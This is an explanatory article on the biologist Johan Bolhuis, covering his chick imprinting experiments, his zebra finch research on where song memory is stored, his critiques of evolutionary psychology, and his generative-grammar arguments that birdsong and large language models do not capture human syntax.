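# Johan J. Bolhuis: from birdsong research to the debate on language and AI

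## Who is Johan Bolhuis, and how was he trained?

Johan J. Bolhuis is a Dutch behavioural biologist who spent the first decades of his career studying how birds learn and remember. In the 2010s he began writing with linguists about what human language is and how it could have evolved. He is emeritus professor of cognitive neurobiology at Utrecht University and affiliated professor in the Department of Psychology at the University of Cambridge. Writers on artificial intelligence cite him for "AI doesn't model human language", a short letter published in *Nature* in March 2024, which he wrote with Stephen Crain, Sandiway Fong and Andrea Moro.

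With that letter, Bolhuis joined a dispute over whether studying machines that produce language can help explain how people produce it. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of text. It produces sentences and essays by making such predictions repeatedly, although its builders never write rules of grammar into it. Generative grammar, a tradition in linguistics that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, treats language as a system in the mind that builds sentence structures. Linguists in this tradition care less about the order of words than about how words group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases.

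Bolhuis sides firmly with the generative tradition. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues called the models "useless for linguistics". Their main reason is that the models analyse strings of words statistically, whereas the human mind builds nested structures and children come to do so with little input. Fluent output does not change their view, and they write that "an LLM may quack like a duck, but isn't one".

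Bolhuis is a zoologist, and his field is relevant to the debate on language and AI. Songbirds learn their songs from adults, roughly as children learn to speak, so anyone who asks which parts of language are unique to humans eventually has to consider birds. While working on newly hatched chicks, Bolhuis also learned to ask which mechanism produces a behaviour before drawing conclusions from it, and he brought this habit to the debate.

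### From Groningen to Cambridge

Bolhuis studied biology at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, where he received his MSc in 1984. As an undergraduate, he also spent 14 months as a guest student in the Department of Zoology at Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge. Neurotree's *Johan J. Bolhuis*, an entry in a user-edited family tree of scientists, lists him as a research assistant to the physiologist Jan Bures in Prague in 1983–1984. It also lists Jaap Kruijt, with whom he worked at Groningen from 1984 to 1989, as his doctoral supervisor.

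Kruijt was an ethologist, a biologist who studies animal behaviour, and had researched how aggression and courtship develop in the jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. In *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, Bolhuis (1991) credited Kruijt with being among the first to ask the same questions about the development of behaviour that ethologists asked about its causes. In Kruijt's account, a young bird's movements at first occur independently and only later combine into larger systems such as feeding or sex. Bolhuis's own doctoral thesis, from 1989, examined how chicks' social preferences develop and how stable they are.

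He then went to Edinburgh to work with the memory researcher Richard Morris, and to Cambridge to work with the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn. By then he and Horn had been publishing together for several years. Horn's group was trying to find where a particular memory lies in a chick's brain. It used imprinting because this kind of learning happens fast and an experimenter can control it completely.

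After Cambridge, Bolhuis became an associate professor at Leiden and, in 2001, took the chair at Utrecht. That same year he won the Dutch Zoology Prize, according to Utrecht University, and began six years as president of the Royal Dutch Zoological Society. At Utrecht his group began studying how songbirds remember the song they copy. Alongside this research, he worked increasingly with linguists. In 2013 he and the linguist Martin Everaert edited the book *Birdsong, Speech, and Language*, and in the same period he began publishing with Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. He is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Behavioural Processes*.

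Bolhuis later returned to Cambridge as a visiting scholar, at Sidney Sussex College in 2014–2015 and at St Catharine's College from 2016 to 2021. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Johan Bolhuis*, the psychology department made him an affiliated lecturer in 2019 and an affiliated professor in 2025. In that departmental biography, he describes himself as a biologist who became more and more interested in the human mind, and in language "as a window to the mind".

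### What a chick knows before it learns

Through imprinting, a newly hatched chick learns to recognise and follow its mother or another conspicuous object. The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s. He thought it differed from all other learning because it needed no obvious reward, could not be undone, and happened only during a short period early in life.

Bolhuis's 1991 review covered 25 years of experiments and contradicted most of these claims. Birds can transfer their attachment to a new object, although the first one often keeps an advantage. The object itself can work as a reward. Bolhuis found little evidence that an internal clock ends the short period for imprinting. Imprinting more probably ends itself, because a chick that has become familiar with one object starts to avoid strange ones.

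In the laboratory, experimenters hatch chicks in the dark, show them an object for an hour or two when they are about a day old, return them to the dark, and later let them choose between that object and a new one. A chick will attach itself to almost any conspicuous object, particularly a moving one such as a rotating red box.

A chick does not treat all objects alike, however, and in 1985 Mark Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn published an experiment that separated what chicks learn from what they are predisposed to prefer. They exposed day-old chicks to a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, or only white light. Either two or 24 hours later, they gave the chicks a choice between the box and the fowl. They scored each chick by the percentage of its approach activity that went towards the fowl, so 50 meant no preference.

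As expected, fowl-trained chicks scored higher than chicks that had seen only light, and box-trained chicks scored lower. These gaps were about as wide at 24 hours as at two, but the scores of all three groups rose over that time. Even the chicks that had imprinted on the box shifted towards a fowl they had never seen before the test. The scores behaved as if the effect of training stayed constant while a separate leaning towards the fowl grew and added to it. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, later confirmed the shift in box-trained chicks.

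A companion experiment of 1985 makes it unlikely that the preference came from something the chicks had seen. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn kept chicks in darkness throughout and put them in running wheels for two one-hour periods. At about 50 hours of age, these chicks preferred the fowl to the box, although they had seen neither before. Chicks that spent no time in the wheels showed no such preference.

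Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the stuffed fowl the chicks were responding to. They reassembled its parts in the wrong places, and in the extreme case cut up the pelt and stuck the pieces on a rotating box. Chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl features left. A head and neck alone, a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat each attracted them as strongly as the whole hen, so what the young bird carries in its brain is much cruder than a picture of a hen.

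Evidence from the brain also suggested that the chicks' leaning towards the fowl was separate from their learning. Horn's group had found a small region of the forebrain in which imprinting changed the chemistry of the cells. Chicks with damage to both sides of this region before training acquired no significant preference for the training object, and damage shortly after training severely impaired their memory of it. Yet Johnson and Horn found that the same damage left the leaning towards the fowl intact, so the cells responsible for it must lie elsewhere. When Bolhuis, Brian McCabe and Horn injected chicks with testosterone, preferences became stronger in fowl-trained chicks but not in box-trained ones. This would fit a hormone that affects the leaning but not the learning, but it is weaker evidence than the damage result because it depends on an interpretation of which process the hormone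 reached.

The two processes also run in parallel, and the first does not control the second. In a further experiment, the researchers exposed the chicks to the red box only after the leaning towards the fowl had appeared, and the chicks still learned it. Bolhuis inferred that the leaning does not restrict what a chick can store in memory. He suggested that it directs the chick towards things with a head and neck, and that the chick then learns to recognise its own mother.

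Bolhuis called this preference a "predisposition" and declined to call it innate. The chick needs no experience of hens to develop it, but it does need some experience at roughly the right age, even if only an hour or two in a wheel. In the 1991 review he called attempts to sort the causes of development into innate and experiential ones "misleading". The preference is therefore "unlearned" only in the narrow sense that the chick did not learn it from the thing it prefers.

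In 2025, Bolhuis and his co-authors wrote that infants build sentence structures for which they have had no relevant input. This claim has the same general form as the one about chicks, that the learner brings something the input does not contain. The chick experiments are not evidence for the claim about infants, but they show how much control such a claim requires, because the experimenters knew everything the birds had ever seen, which nobody can know about a child.

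### How it works and how it evolved

As early as 1991, Bolhuis distinguished the causes of imprinting from its use to the animal and said he would deal with the causes. The distinction goes back to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 listed four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism in the body and brain produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose in the history of the species. A complete account needs all four answers, and none can replace another.

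The chick's predisposition, for example, presumably helps it stay close to its mother, which would explain why natural selection kept it. But nobody could deduce from this that a polecat would work as well as a hen, or that the cells involved lie outside the region that stores the memory. Many mechanisms would have done the same job, and only experiments could show which of them chicks have.

Bolhuis used the distinction in a polemical 2009 *Nature* essay, "Can evolution explain how minds work?", written with the psychologist Clive Wynne. They objected to researchers who expect human-like thinking in animals because the animals are related to us. Related species may differ, and distant ones may evolve similar abilities independently, which biologists call convergence. Bolhuis and Wynne saw no reason to assume either. In the extract printed in Cognition and Culture's *A debate in Nature on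 Darwin and the mind*, they concluded that evolutionary theory can suggest hypotheses about the mechanisms of thought but "cannot be used to actually study these mechanisms".

Lewis Wolpert, Sara Shettleworth and the primatologist Frans de Waal wrote to *Nature* in defence of evolutionary analysis. De Waal answered that refusing to assume continuity between humans and other animals had done more harm than assuming it. For much of the twentieth century, he wrote, psychologists underestimated animals because they gave them tasks unrelated to their natural lives. This is a strong point about how to do research. It doesn't change the logical distinction, since Bolhuis and Wynne had allowed that evolution could supply clues, but it does suggest that they undervalued those clues.

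Bolhuis next criticised evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by a problem our Stone Age ancestors faced. In *Darwin in Mind*, Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011) examined one of the field's best-known findings, that people are good at spotting cheats in social exchanges. The original researchers attributed this skill to a long history of exchanging favours. Bolhuis and his colleagues pointed out that the same data also fit a history of competition between cultural groups, as well as explanations that do not involve evolution. The experiments had tested how people reason now, but not how they came to reason that way.

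In *Evolution cannot explain how minds work* (2015), written for a journal issue in honour of the ethologist Jerry Hogan, Bolhuis answered no to the question in the title of the *Nature* essay. He argued that questions of evolution and questions of mechanism are logically distinct. He also argued that the data on learning and memory favour general processes that work in much the same way across very different animals. He made an exception for language, whose power to combine elements he considered unique to humans.

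The best reply from the other side came later, in Nettle and Scott-Phillips's *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (2023). They accept that Tinbergen's questions are distinct but deny that evolutionary psychologists confuse them. They argue that evolutionary psychologists, like other psychologists, want to explain mechanisms, and that they use a mechanism's probable function as a guide in looking for it. If our ancestors gained by exchanging favours, for example, it makes sense to look for an ability to remember partners and notice cheating. Nettle and Scott-Phillips suggest that "Adaptationist Cognitive Science" would have been a better name for the field.

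They add that psychologists of every school assign functions to memory and to vision, such as recognising objects, and they argue that an organ can have a function only because natural selection shaped it. They name the 2011 paper as an example of the idea that a few powerful, general mechanisms account for most of what the mind does. They reply that such mechanisms would also be products of selection, so the idea is itself an evolutionary one. They also doubt that mechanisms so general could do everything that minds do.

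This answers a good part of the charge. If evolutionary psychologists use function only as a source of hypotheses, they are doing what Bolhuis explicitly permits, and Bolhuis and colleagues conceded in 2011 that evolutionary psychologists test predictions about mechanisms by experiment. The two sides still disagree about how good a guide function is to mechanism. Evolutionary psychologists work on the assumption that the mind has roughly one mechanism for each problem that biologists distinguish, and Nettle and Scott-Phillips admit that this could be wrong. Bolhuis and his co-authors argue against it by citing the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a single simple rule of learning that accounts for experiments on foraging honeybees, on goldfish avoiding something unpleasant and on humans drawing inferences. This is good evidence that some learning is general, but it cannot show that all learning is, as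 Bolhuis concedes by making an exception for language. He needed other grounds for that exception, and he looked for them first in the brains of songbirds.

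## What did his experiments show about how songbirds remember a song?

Apes, our closest relatives, cannot learn sounds by imitation as songbirds do. To study this kind of learning, Bolhuis chose the zebra finch, a small Australian species in which only the males sing. A young male copies the song of an adult tutor, usually its father, and keeps that song for life. Bolhuis wanted to know where in the brain the memory of the tutor's song is stored. Horn had asked the same question about imprinting in chicks, but a finch also has to reproduce what it remembers.

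### Listening, then practising

A zebra finch learns its song in two phases. First it listens to a tutor's song and memorizes it. Later it sings, listens to itself and adjusts its song until it resembles the one it remembers. Its early attempts, which biologists call subsong, are soft and variable. Over the following weeks they settle into a fixed sequence of sounds, which hardly changes after that.

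The two phases overlap in zebra finches but are months apart in white-crowned sparrows, so researchers could disrupt one without affecting the other. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) reviews these experiments. Sparrows that heard a tutor in spring and then lived in isolation still developed normal songs when they began to sing in autumn. Sparrows did not develop normal songs if they had never heard a tutor or if experimenters deafened them between the two phases. The bird must therefore remember the song for months before it starts singing, and must hear its own voice to use that memory, which researchers call a template.

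Infants learn to speak in a similar order. They listen first, then babble, much as young birds produce subsong, and later say words. Both learn best early in life. According to *Neurogenomic insights into the behavioral and vocal development of the zebra finch*, adult tutors change their song when they sing near young birds, as people change their speech when they talk to infants.

Bolhuis, Gobes and colleagues (2012), in *Learning-Related Neuronal Activation in the Zebra Finch Song System Nucleus HVC*, extended the comparison to the brain. Roughly speaking, people produce speech with Broca's area and the parts of the frontal lobe around it, and perceive and remember speech with regions of the temporal lobe, including Wernicke's area. Bolhuis and his co-authors saw a similar division in songbirds, between the song system and the hearing areas outside it. The parallel concerns how birds and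 infants learn sounds, not whether birdsong has anything like the syntax of language.

### Finding the cells that respond

The song system is a set of connected cell clusters that control singing and vocal practice. One pathway runs from a cluster called HVC through another, RA, to the nerve that controls the vocal organ. HVC seems to set the pace, since cooling it makes a bird sing more slowly. Another pathway, which young birds need for learning, loops from HVC through deeper parts of the forebrain. The NCM lies outside this system, among the higher hearing areas.

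To see which of these areas responded to a song, Bolhuis's group used an immediate early gene called ZENK. Active nerve cells switch this gene on, and its protein builds up in them. The researchers played a song to a bird, killed the bird about an hour after the song ended, stained thin slices of its brain and counted the cells that contained the protein. The method can compare whole brain regions cell by cell, but it gives only one measurement per bird and doesn't show why a cell was active. Other researchers had already used it to show that hearing song activates the NCM and a neighbouring area but not the song system, which becomes active when the bird itself sings.

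In 2000, Bolhuis and three colleagues published a study in *PNAS* that linked the NCM's response to song with learning. They had raised young males on taped song and played them the same song again in adulthood. The more elements (continuous sounds within a song) a male had copied from the tape, the more active cells it had in the NCM. A year later the group found the same relationship in males that had grown up with their families, so rearing with tapes did not explain it.

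In 2004, Nienke Terpstra, Bolhuis and Ardie den Boer-Visser tested whether differences in attention could explain the correlation between how much a male had copied and how strongly he responded to song. Males that pay more attention to song might copy more when young and respond more strongly to any song as adults. The researchers played adult males either the tutor song, their own song or a stranger's song. The correlation appeared only in the males that heard the tutor song, whereas attention should have produced it with all three. This result counts strongly against the attention explanation, but it is also a little puzzling. A good copy sounds much like the original, so a good learner's own song might be expected to activate the same memory.

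A brain area can be active during remembering without holding the memory, so the group next damaged the NCM. In 2007, Sharon Gobes and Bolhuis injected a toxin that killed cells there in adult male zebra finches. The birds became significantly worse at recognizing the tutor song, but they still sang their own copies of it normally.

### The bird's own song

If the NCM holds a memory of the tutor song, the song system might hold a memory of the bird's own song. In 2012, Bolhuis and colleagues tested this by counting active cells in HVC and two other clusters of the song system in 29 males whose NCM they had measured earlier. On average, these males had copied 49% of the elements in their tutor's song, whereas unrelated males shared about 10%. The birds had heard the recordings in the dark, which kept them from singing, because singing would have activated the song system.

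Overall, the three kinds of song produced similar numbers of active cells. But among the 11 males that heard their own song, those that had copied more of the tutor song had more active cells in HVC (r = 0.65, p = 0.029). The coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that all the birds fall exactly on a rising line. A value of 0.65 indicates a clear tendency with many exceptions, and differences in copying account for about 42% of the variation in the cell counts. The p-value means that if copying and HVC activity were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still appear in about 3% of samples of this size.

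This is fairly weak evidence. With only 11 birds, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Bolhuis and his colleagues also calculated nine correlations, one for each pairing of three clusters with three songs, and only this one passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If no real relationship existed and the nine tests were independent, at least one would still pass more than a third of the time.

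The contrast with the tutor song depends on a single bird. Among the nine males that heard the tutor song, the correlation in HVC was 0.30, which is not significant. One male had copied its tutor well but had very few active cells. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.76 and becomes significant. The researchers reported this but kept the bird in the analysis because they had no formal reason to exclude it. They also acknowledged that a good learner's song is so similar to its tutor's that HVC might respond to either one because it resembles the other. Electrode recordings better support their interpretation, since they show that most HVC cells in adult males respond more to the bird's own song than to the tutor's or a stranger's.

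### Left and right in sleeping birds

In most people, language activates the left side of the brain more than the right, and activity tends to shift leftwards as people get better at a language they are learning. *Learning-related brain hemispheric dominance in sleeping songbirds* (Moorman, Gobes and colleagues, 2015), a study from Bolhuis's group, looked for something similar in young finches that were about 56 days old and still practising. During the day the birds heard the tutor song, a stranger's song or nothing, and the researchers killed them three hours after the lights went out. The Zenk protein peaks an hour or two after a cell becomes active and has almost disappeared after four hours, so most of the cells containing it had probably been active during sleep.

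Among the 17 birds that the researchers could compare, those that had copied the song better had more of their NCM activity on the left (r = 0.630, p = 0.007). As a group, the eight good learners had more NCM activity on the left, while the nine poor learners had more on the right. HVC was more active on the right regardless of how well a bird had learned. In an earlier study of awake birds that were not singing, the research group had found HVC more active on the left.

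Moorman and colleagues had expected that playing the tutor song by day would cause extra processing at night, but what the birds had heard that day made no difference. The pattern in the NCM is therefore related to how well a bird has learned so far. The study cannot show whether activity on the left helps a bird learn or results from having learned. The pattern resembles the one in humans, but the researchers knew of almost no studies of language and the two hemispheres in sleeping people, so the comparison is between sleeping birds and people who are awake. A 2024 follow-up, *Hemispheric dominance in HVC is experience-dependent in juvenile male zebra finches*, studied young males raised without adult song and concluded that the balance between the two sides of HVC depends on experience.

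### Does the NCM hold the template?

By 2007, Bolhuis's group had shown that activity in the NCM rises with the amount a male has learned, and that adult males need the NCM to respond normally to the tutor song. These results do not establish that the NCM holds the template, the memory a young bird uses to correct its own singing.

The correlation with learning is not unique to the NCM. Van der Kant, Derégnaucourt and colleagues (2013) found in *Representation of Early Sensory Experience in the Adult Auditory Midbrain* that the auditory midbrain, an earlier stage on the route from the ear, also responds selectively to the tutor song, and does so more strongly in males that copied more of it. Brain scans in *Tracing development of song memory with fMRI in zebra finches* showed that learning from a second tutor changed responses in the midbrain and in a part of the forebrain that researchers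 compare to the human prefrontal cortex. Learning evidently leaves traces in several brain regions, and any one of them may not be the memory that guides practice.

The 2007 damage experiment is better evidence, but it measured behaviour that involves more than memory. As Fujii, Ikebuchi and Okanoya (2021) note in *Sex differences in the development and expression of a preference*, the damaged males approached the tutor song less selectively. A male that still knew the song but had lost interest in it would do the same. Yazaki-Sugiyama adds that damage may impair a bird's ability to tell songs apart while leaving the memory intact. The males were also adults, so they had finished learning and no longer needed a template to copy.

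In 2006 Bolhuis and Manfred Gahr acknowledged that the NCM might only relay a memory stored elsewhere. In 2008 Sarah London and David Clayton blocked a chemical signal in the NCM of young males during tutoring. These birds grew up to sing poor copies of the tutor's song, although they could still tell songs apart. To copy a song well, a young bird therefore needs its NCM to work normally while it hears its tutor. In 2012 Bolhuis and his co-authors repeated a prediction that would directly test whether the NCM holds the template. If it does, damaging it in young males should spoil the development of their song.

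A group in Zurich tested whether young zebra finches store the memorised song, or template, in the NCM. Zebra finches begin to produce subsong about 30 days after hatching, and a male separated from its father at 40 days can still develop a good copy of his song, so it must have memorised the song by then. Canopoli, Zai and Hahnloser (2016), in *Lesions of a higher auditory brain area during a sensorimotor period*, injected a toxin into the NCM of five males at about 41 days and kept them away from adult song afterwards. Five other males had no operation. If the template was in the NCM, the damaged birds would have lost it before doing most of their practice.

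The damaged males still learned their tutors' songs. When the birds were about 11 weeks old, software scored how closely their songs matched their tutors', from 0 to 100. The damaged males averaged 43 and the others 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. The damaged males scored only about 28 when compared with strangers' songs, so they had copied their own tutors and not just developed a typical zebra finch song. Canopoli and colleagues concluded that a bird needs the NCM to acquire the memory, but not to keep it or to use it when practicing.

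This result counts against the simplest version of Bolhuis's hypothesis, in which the NCM alone holds the template, but it does not rule out a smaller role for the NCM. With five birds in each group and such variable scores, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and 20 points is roughly the whole gap between copying a tutor and not copying one. The visible damage also shrinks over time, so the researchers could not check how much of the NCM they had initially destroyed. They did no sham operations, but this matters less because sham operations help explain an impairment, and they found none.

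If the template is elsewhere, the obvious place to look is the song system, the part of the brain that controls singing. *Early Auditory Experience Modifies Neuronal Firing Properties* (Kudo, Morohashi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2020) cites studies that place a memory of the tutor song there. In young zebra finches, some sites in HVC respond most to the tutor song at first and switch to the bird's own song after about 70 days. HVC may hold the template for a time, or it may only receive signals about the tutor song from another area.

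Yazaki-Sugiyama proposes that a bird may have two templates, a memory of the tutor's song and a motor template for its own. Brothers copy different parts of their father's song, and a male's song becomes fixed at a certain age even if the copy is poor. Neither fact makes sense if a bird keeps correcting its song until it matches the tutor's. Adults also seem to keep a model of their own song. When experimenters use an unpleasant stimulus to shift the pitch of one note, the note returns to its old pitch after they stop. A motor template in HVC would agree with Bolhuis's 2012 suggestion.

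She calls the higher hearing area a "strong, but likely not exclusive, candidate" for the site of the tutor memory. Her laboratory found a small group of NCM cells in young males that respond almost exclusively to the tutor song, and not to the bird's own. They acquire this preference within about an hour of hearing the tutor sing. In young birds, NCM cells that respond to the tutor song also send HVC connections that disappear by adulthood. Killing these cells disrupted song learning in young males but not in adults. This seems to conflict with the Zurich result. Both results might hold if the cells pass the memory on to HVC before the age at which the Zurich group operated, but this has not yet been tested.

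Females remember their father's song but never sing it, so studying them helps to separate recognition from practice. In *Functions of the Auditory Forebrain for Song Memory and Preference Behavior*, Liu, Morohashi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2026) let adult females choose between two perches, one that played the father's song when they landed on it and one that played a stranger's. In six of the females, they then killed the NCM cells that had been active during the father's song. Two weeks later, these females' hops for the father's song had fallen from an average of 96 to 35, while their hops for the stranger's song had not changed significantly. Yet their preference, measured as the balance between the two songs, did not fall significantly (p = 0.063). The females still favoured their father's song, and with only six birds, it is unclear how much the damage weakened that preference.

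In recordings from other females, cells that preferred the father's song were no more common in the NCM than cells that preferred other songs, and no more common in females that had grown up with their father than in females separated from him ten days after hatching. Liu and colleagues infer that the adult female NCM does not store the father's song in cells reserved for it, as the NCM of young males seems to do. The female NCM may instead identify songs through the combined activity of many cells. The researchers trained a computer program to identify songs from the recorded activity. When they left out most of the cells that responded to the father's song, the program became worse at recognising that song but not the others.

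The same laboratory had recently found no surplus of cells preferring the tutor song in adult males either. So the NCM takes part when a young male memorises its tutor's song, and it influences how adults of both sexes respond to a familiar song, but nobody has yet found where an adult bird stores the memory. Bolhuis also drew a more general distinction between the brain areas a bird uses to recognise a song and those it uses to sing one. This distinction has held up better than his proposal about where the template lies, although the two sets of areas clearly exchange signals while a young bird is learning.

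## Why did a birdsong researcher conclude that only humans have language?

Bolhuis turned to linguists to find out whether birdsong has anything like grammar. In 2011 he, Berwick and the birdsong researchers Kazuo Okanoya and Gabriel Beckers published "Songs to syntax", a comparison of birdsong with human syntax. *Birdsong, Speech, and Language*, the 2013 volume he edited with Everaert, has a foreword by Berwick and Chomsky. He gave the fullest statement of his position in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), written with Chomsky, Berwick and the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall.

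They wrote that nobody had yet found syntax like ours in any other species. They did not rule it out in advance, since apes might have inherited it from an ancestor they share with us, or songbirds might have evolved it independently. They thought songbirds and parrots were arguably the strongest candidates. The conclusion therefore depends on what researchers have looked for and their failure so far to find it.

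### What counts as language

In the 2014 essay, language means a system in the brain that computes structured expressions. People can externalise these expressions in speech or sign, and some who are both deaf and blind seem able to do so through touch. Communication is much broader, since all animals and possibly plants communicate. People use language to communicate, which may help explain why language persisted and why individual languages change. Bolhuis and his co-authors deny that it explains how the system works, because they separate questions of evolution from questions of mechanism, as Bolhuis had done in earlier work.

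If language is not speech, then his own field, birdsong research, may help explain how speech evolved, but not how language did.

Bolhuis's definition of language leaves out much of what people share with other animals, such as calling, listening and imitating, but it doesn't by itself make language uniquely human. Whether some animal also has a system that builds such structures is still a question of fact, and a bird could in principle have one.

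### How merge builds a sentence

Merge combines exactly two elements into a set. From *the* and *apples* it forms {the, apples}. It can then apply to its own output, combining that set with *ate* to form {ate, {the, apples}}. The inner braces show that *the apples* is a phrase, whereas *ate the* is not. A set has no order, so {the, apples} and {apples, the} are the same set. The words form a sequence only when someone speaks, signs or writes them. Because merge can apply repeatedly, it can build an unlimited number of sentences from a finite vocabulary.

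The essay's other example is *guess what boys eat*. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, just as it would build {boys, {eat, apples}}. Here *what* is the object of *eat*, the thing eaten. Merge can also take an element from inside the structure and join it to the whole, which gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}, with two copies of *what*. The inner copy still stands for the thing eaten and the outer copy marks the question, so the whole means roughly "for what *x*, boys eat *x*". Speakers normally pronounce only the outer copy.

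Linguists call this apparent movement "displacement". It follows from merge without any further rule. Programming languages do not have it, and it makes sentences harder to parse, so it would be an odd feature in a system that evolved to make communication easy.

People's judgments about pronouns suggest that they do use such structures. In *Language*, a 2015 follow-up, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues compared "He said John ordered sushi" with "While he was holding pasta, John ordered sushi". *He* comes before *John* in both sentences, but can refer to John only in the second. This is because the words are grouped differently. In the first sentence, *he* combines directly with a phrase that contains *John*, while in the second, *he* is inside the *while* clause and *John* is outside it. Bolhuis and his colleagues write that the same kind of relation governs how questions form and where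 negative words can occur in all languages that linguists have studied seriously.

Bolhuis and his co-authors also defend a stronger idea, the Strong Minimalist Thesis. Under this thesis, merge and a general preference for efficient computation account for much of human syntax, once merge connects both to thought and to speech or sign. They concede that it is "far from being established". The claim about hierarchy is safer, because most current theories of grammar, including several rivals to Chomsky's, have some operation that builds phrases out of phrases.

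### What birdsong lacks

Birdsong also has rules about the order of its elements, which biologists call phonological syntax. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, cite "Songs to syntax" for the view that a finite-state automaton can capture the dependencies in other species' signals. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which allows only certain sounds to come next. It can produce loops, branches and very long songs, but it cannot keep track of an unlimited number of unfinished items.

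Human grammar requires this. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", a listener has to remember *cat* until hearing *escaped*, while pairing *dog* with *chased*. Grammar sets no limit on how many such clauses can be nested, but people lose track after two or three.

Birdsong also lacks a link between grouping and meaning. The phrase *visiting relatives* can mean relatives who visit or the act of visiting them. The words and their order are the same in both cases, and only the structure differs. Bolhuis and his co-authors found no evidence that the patterns in a song combine meanings in this way.

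Other researchers think birdsong is less limited. In 2006 Timothy Gentner and colleagues reported that songbirds can learn recursive patterns, and in 2011 Abe and Watanabe reported that songbirds spontaneously tell syntactic rules apart. Beckers, Bolhuis, Okanoya and Berwick replied in 2012 that it was premature to credit songbirds with a context-free grammar, a rule system that allows nesting.

Gentner's group later took a statistical approach. In *Parallels in the sequential organization of birdsong and human speech* (2019), Sainburg, Theilman and colleagues measured how much information one sound in a sequence carries about a later one. If each sound depended only on the last few, this information would fall quickly with distance. In several songbird species, as in several human languages, they found a pattern that indicated both hierarchical organisation and short-range dependence. This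 is the most direct challenge to the idea that birdsong is only a chain of local choices, but the evidence is indirect because hierarchy is only one possible explanation of the pattern. It also does not show that any larger unit of song has a meaning built from its parts.

### Do bird calls combine meanings?

Calls are a better place to look for meaning than songs, because researchers can observe how other birds respond to them. In 2016 Toshitaka Suzuki, David Wheatcroft and Michael Griesser reported "compositional syntax" in the calls of Japanese tits. One call makes other tits scan for danger, and another makes them approach. When they hear the two calls in that order, they do both, but they respond much less to the reverse order. Engesser, Ridley and Townsend made a similar claim that year for the southern pied babbler, an African bird.

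Bolhuis, Beckers, Everaert, Berwick and the linguist Riny Huybregts disputed these claims in a June 2018 essay. Two groups of critics responded, and Bolhuis, Beckers and colleagues (2018) replied to both that September in *The slings and arrows of comparative linguistics*. The central issue was compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine.

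Suzuki's group accepted this definition and pointed out that it mentions neither hierarchy nor the free production of new combinations. Bolhuis and his colleagues replied that the definition makes little sense without both, because an animal that uses only a few combinations could memorise each one with its meaning, as people memorise single words. They also argued that the effect of order was the wrong kind of evidence. Suzuki's group had acknowledged that reversing the calls made the message unclear rather than changing its meaning. Bolhuis and his colleagues argued that in human language both orders of two elements would mean something, even if one sounded wrong. French speakers say *arbre vert* (green tree) but *vieil arbre* (old tree), and the adjective modifies the noun in the same way in both.

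The point about order is convincing, since birds can prefer calls in a certain order without combining them into a structure. The point about memorising is weaker. In 2017 Suzuki's group reported that wild birds applied their ordering rule to call sequences that were new to them, which a memorised list of combinations would not explain. Still, a rule for placing one call before another is far from a system that can apply to its own output.

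Townsend and colleagues proposed that simple combination is a separate component of language, that some birds share it, and that full syntax builds on it. Bolhuis's group answered that the rule that generates complex phrases also generates simple ones, so anyone who adds a second mechanism has to justify it. This argument is reasonable for humans, but it does not exclude a simpler mechanism in birds, where there are no complex phrases to explain, or in human ancestors who did not yet have any.

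### The 2026 comparisons of song and speech

Headlines about two large findings in 2026 made birdsong and language seem more alike. In a study published in *Science*, Logan James, Jon Sakata and colleagues compared the songs of 367 bird species with speech and singing in 52 languages. The Swiss magazine Tierwelt's *Vogelgesang gleicht menschlicher Sprache stärker als gedacht* (2026) describes three patterns that the birds shared with people. Pitch rarely jumps far from one sound to the next, the sounds follow a regular beat, and the last sound of a phrase is longer.

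The researchers had expected stronger similarities in birds that learn their songs. They compared songbirds and hummingbirds, which learn, with close relatives that do not, and found hardly any effect of learning. They suspect that how animals coordinate breathing with their vocal muscles contributes to the patterns, but recordings alone cannot confirm this.

The study does not affect Bolhuis's claim about syntax. Pitch, rhythm and the length of sounds belong to externalisation, where he had always expected parallels. If birds that never learn a song show the same patterns, those patterns do not require anything like language.

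The other study, by Simon Kirby, Okanoya and colleagues, is closer to the dispute because it concerns sequences. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Birdsong shows patterns similar to human language*, the notes of Bengalese finches form word-like sequences whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as in human languages. Under this law, a few items are very common and most are rare. The team had earlier found the same pattern in humpback whales. *Do Birds Learn Like Babies?*, an announcement from BFHU, a group that supports the Hebrew University, suggests as an explanation that such patterns make communication easier to learn and pass on.

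This weakens any claim that the statistics of language are unique to humans, but Bolhuis's claim is about structure. Shuffling the words in a novel would destroy its sentences but leave the word frequencies unchanged. A frequency pattern therefore cannot show whether units combine into phrases or whether those phrases mean anything.

### A recent and rapid origin?

Syntax could be unique to humans however it arose, but the 2014 essay also proposes a history, starting from the simplicity of merge. Most of what language needs already existed. For example, mammals in general may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*, and efficient computation is probably older than our species. The missing parts were merge, word-like concepts for it to combine, and some way to externalise the result.

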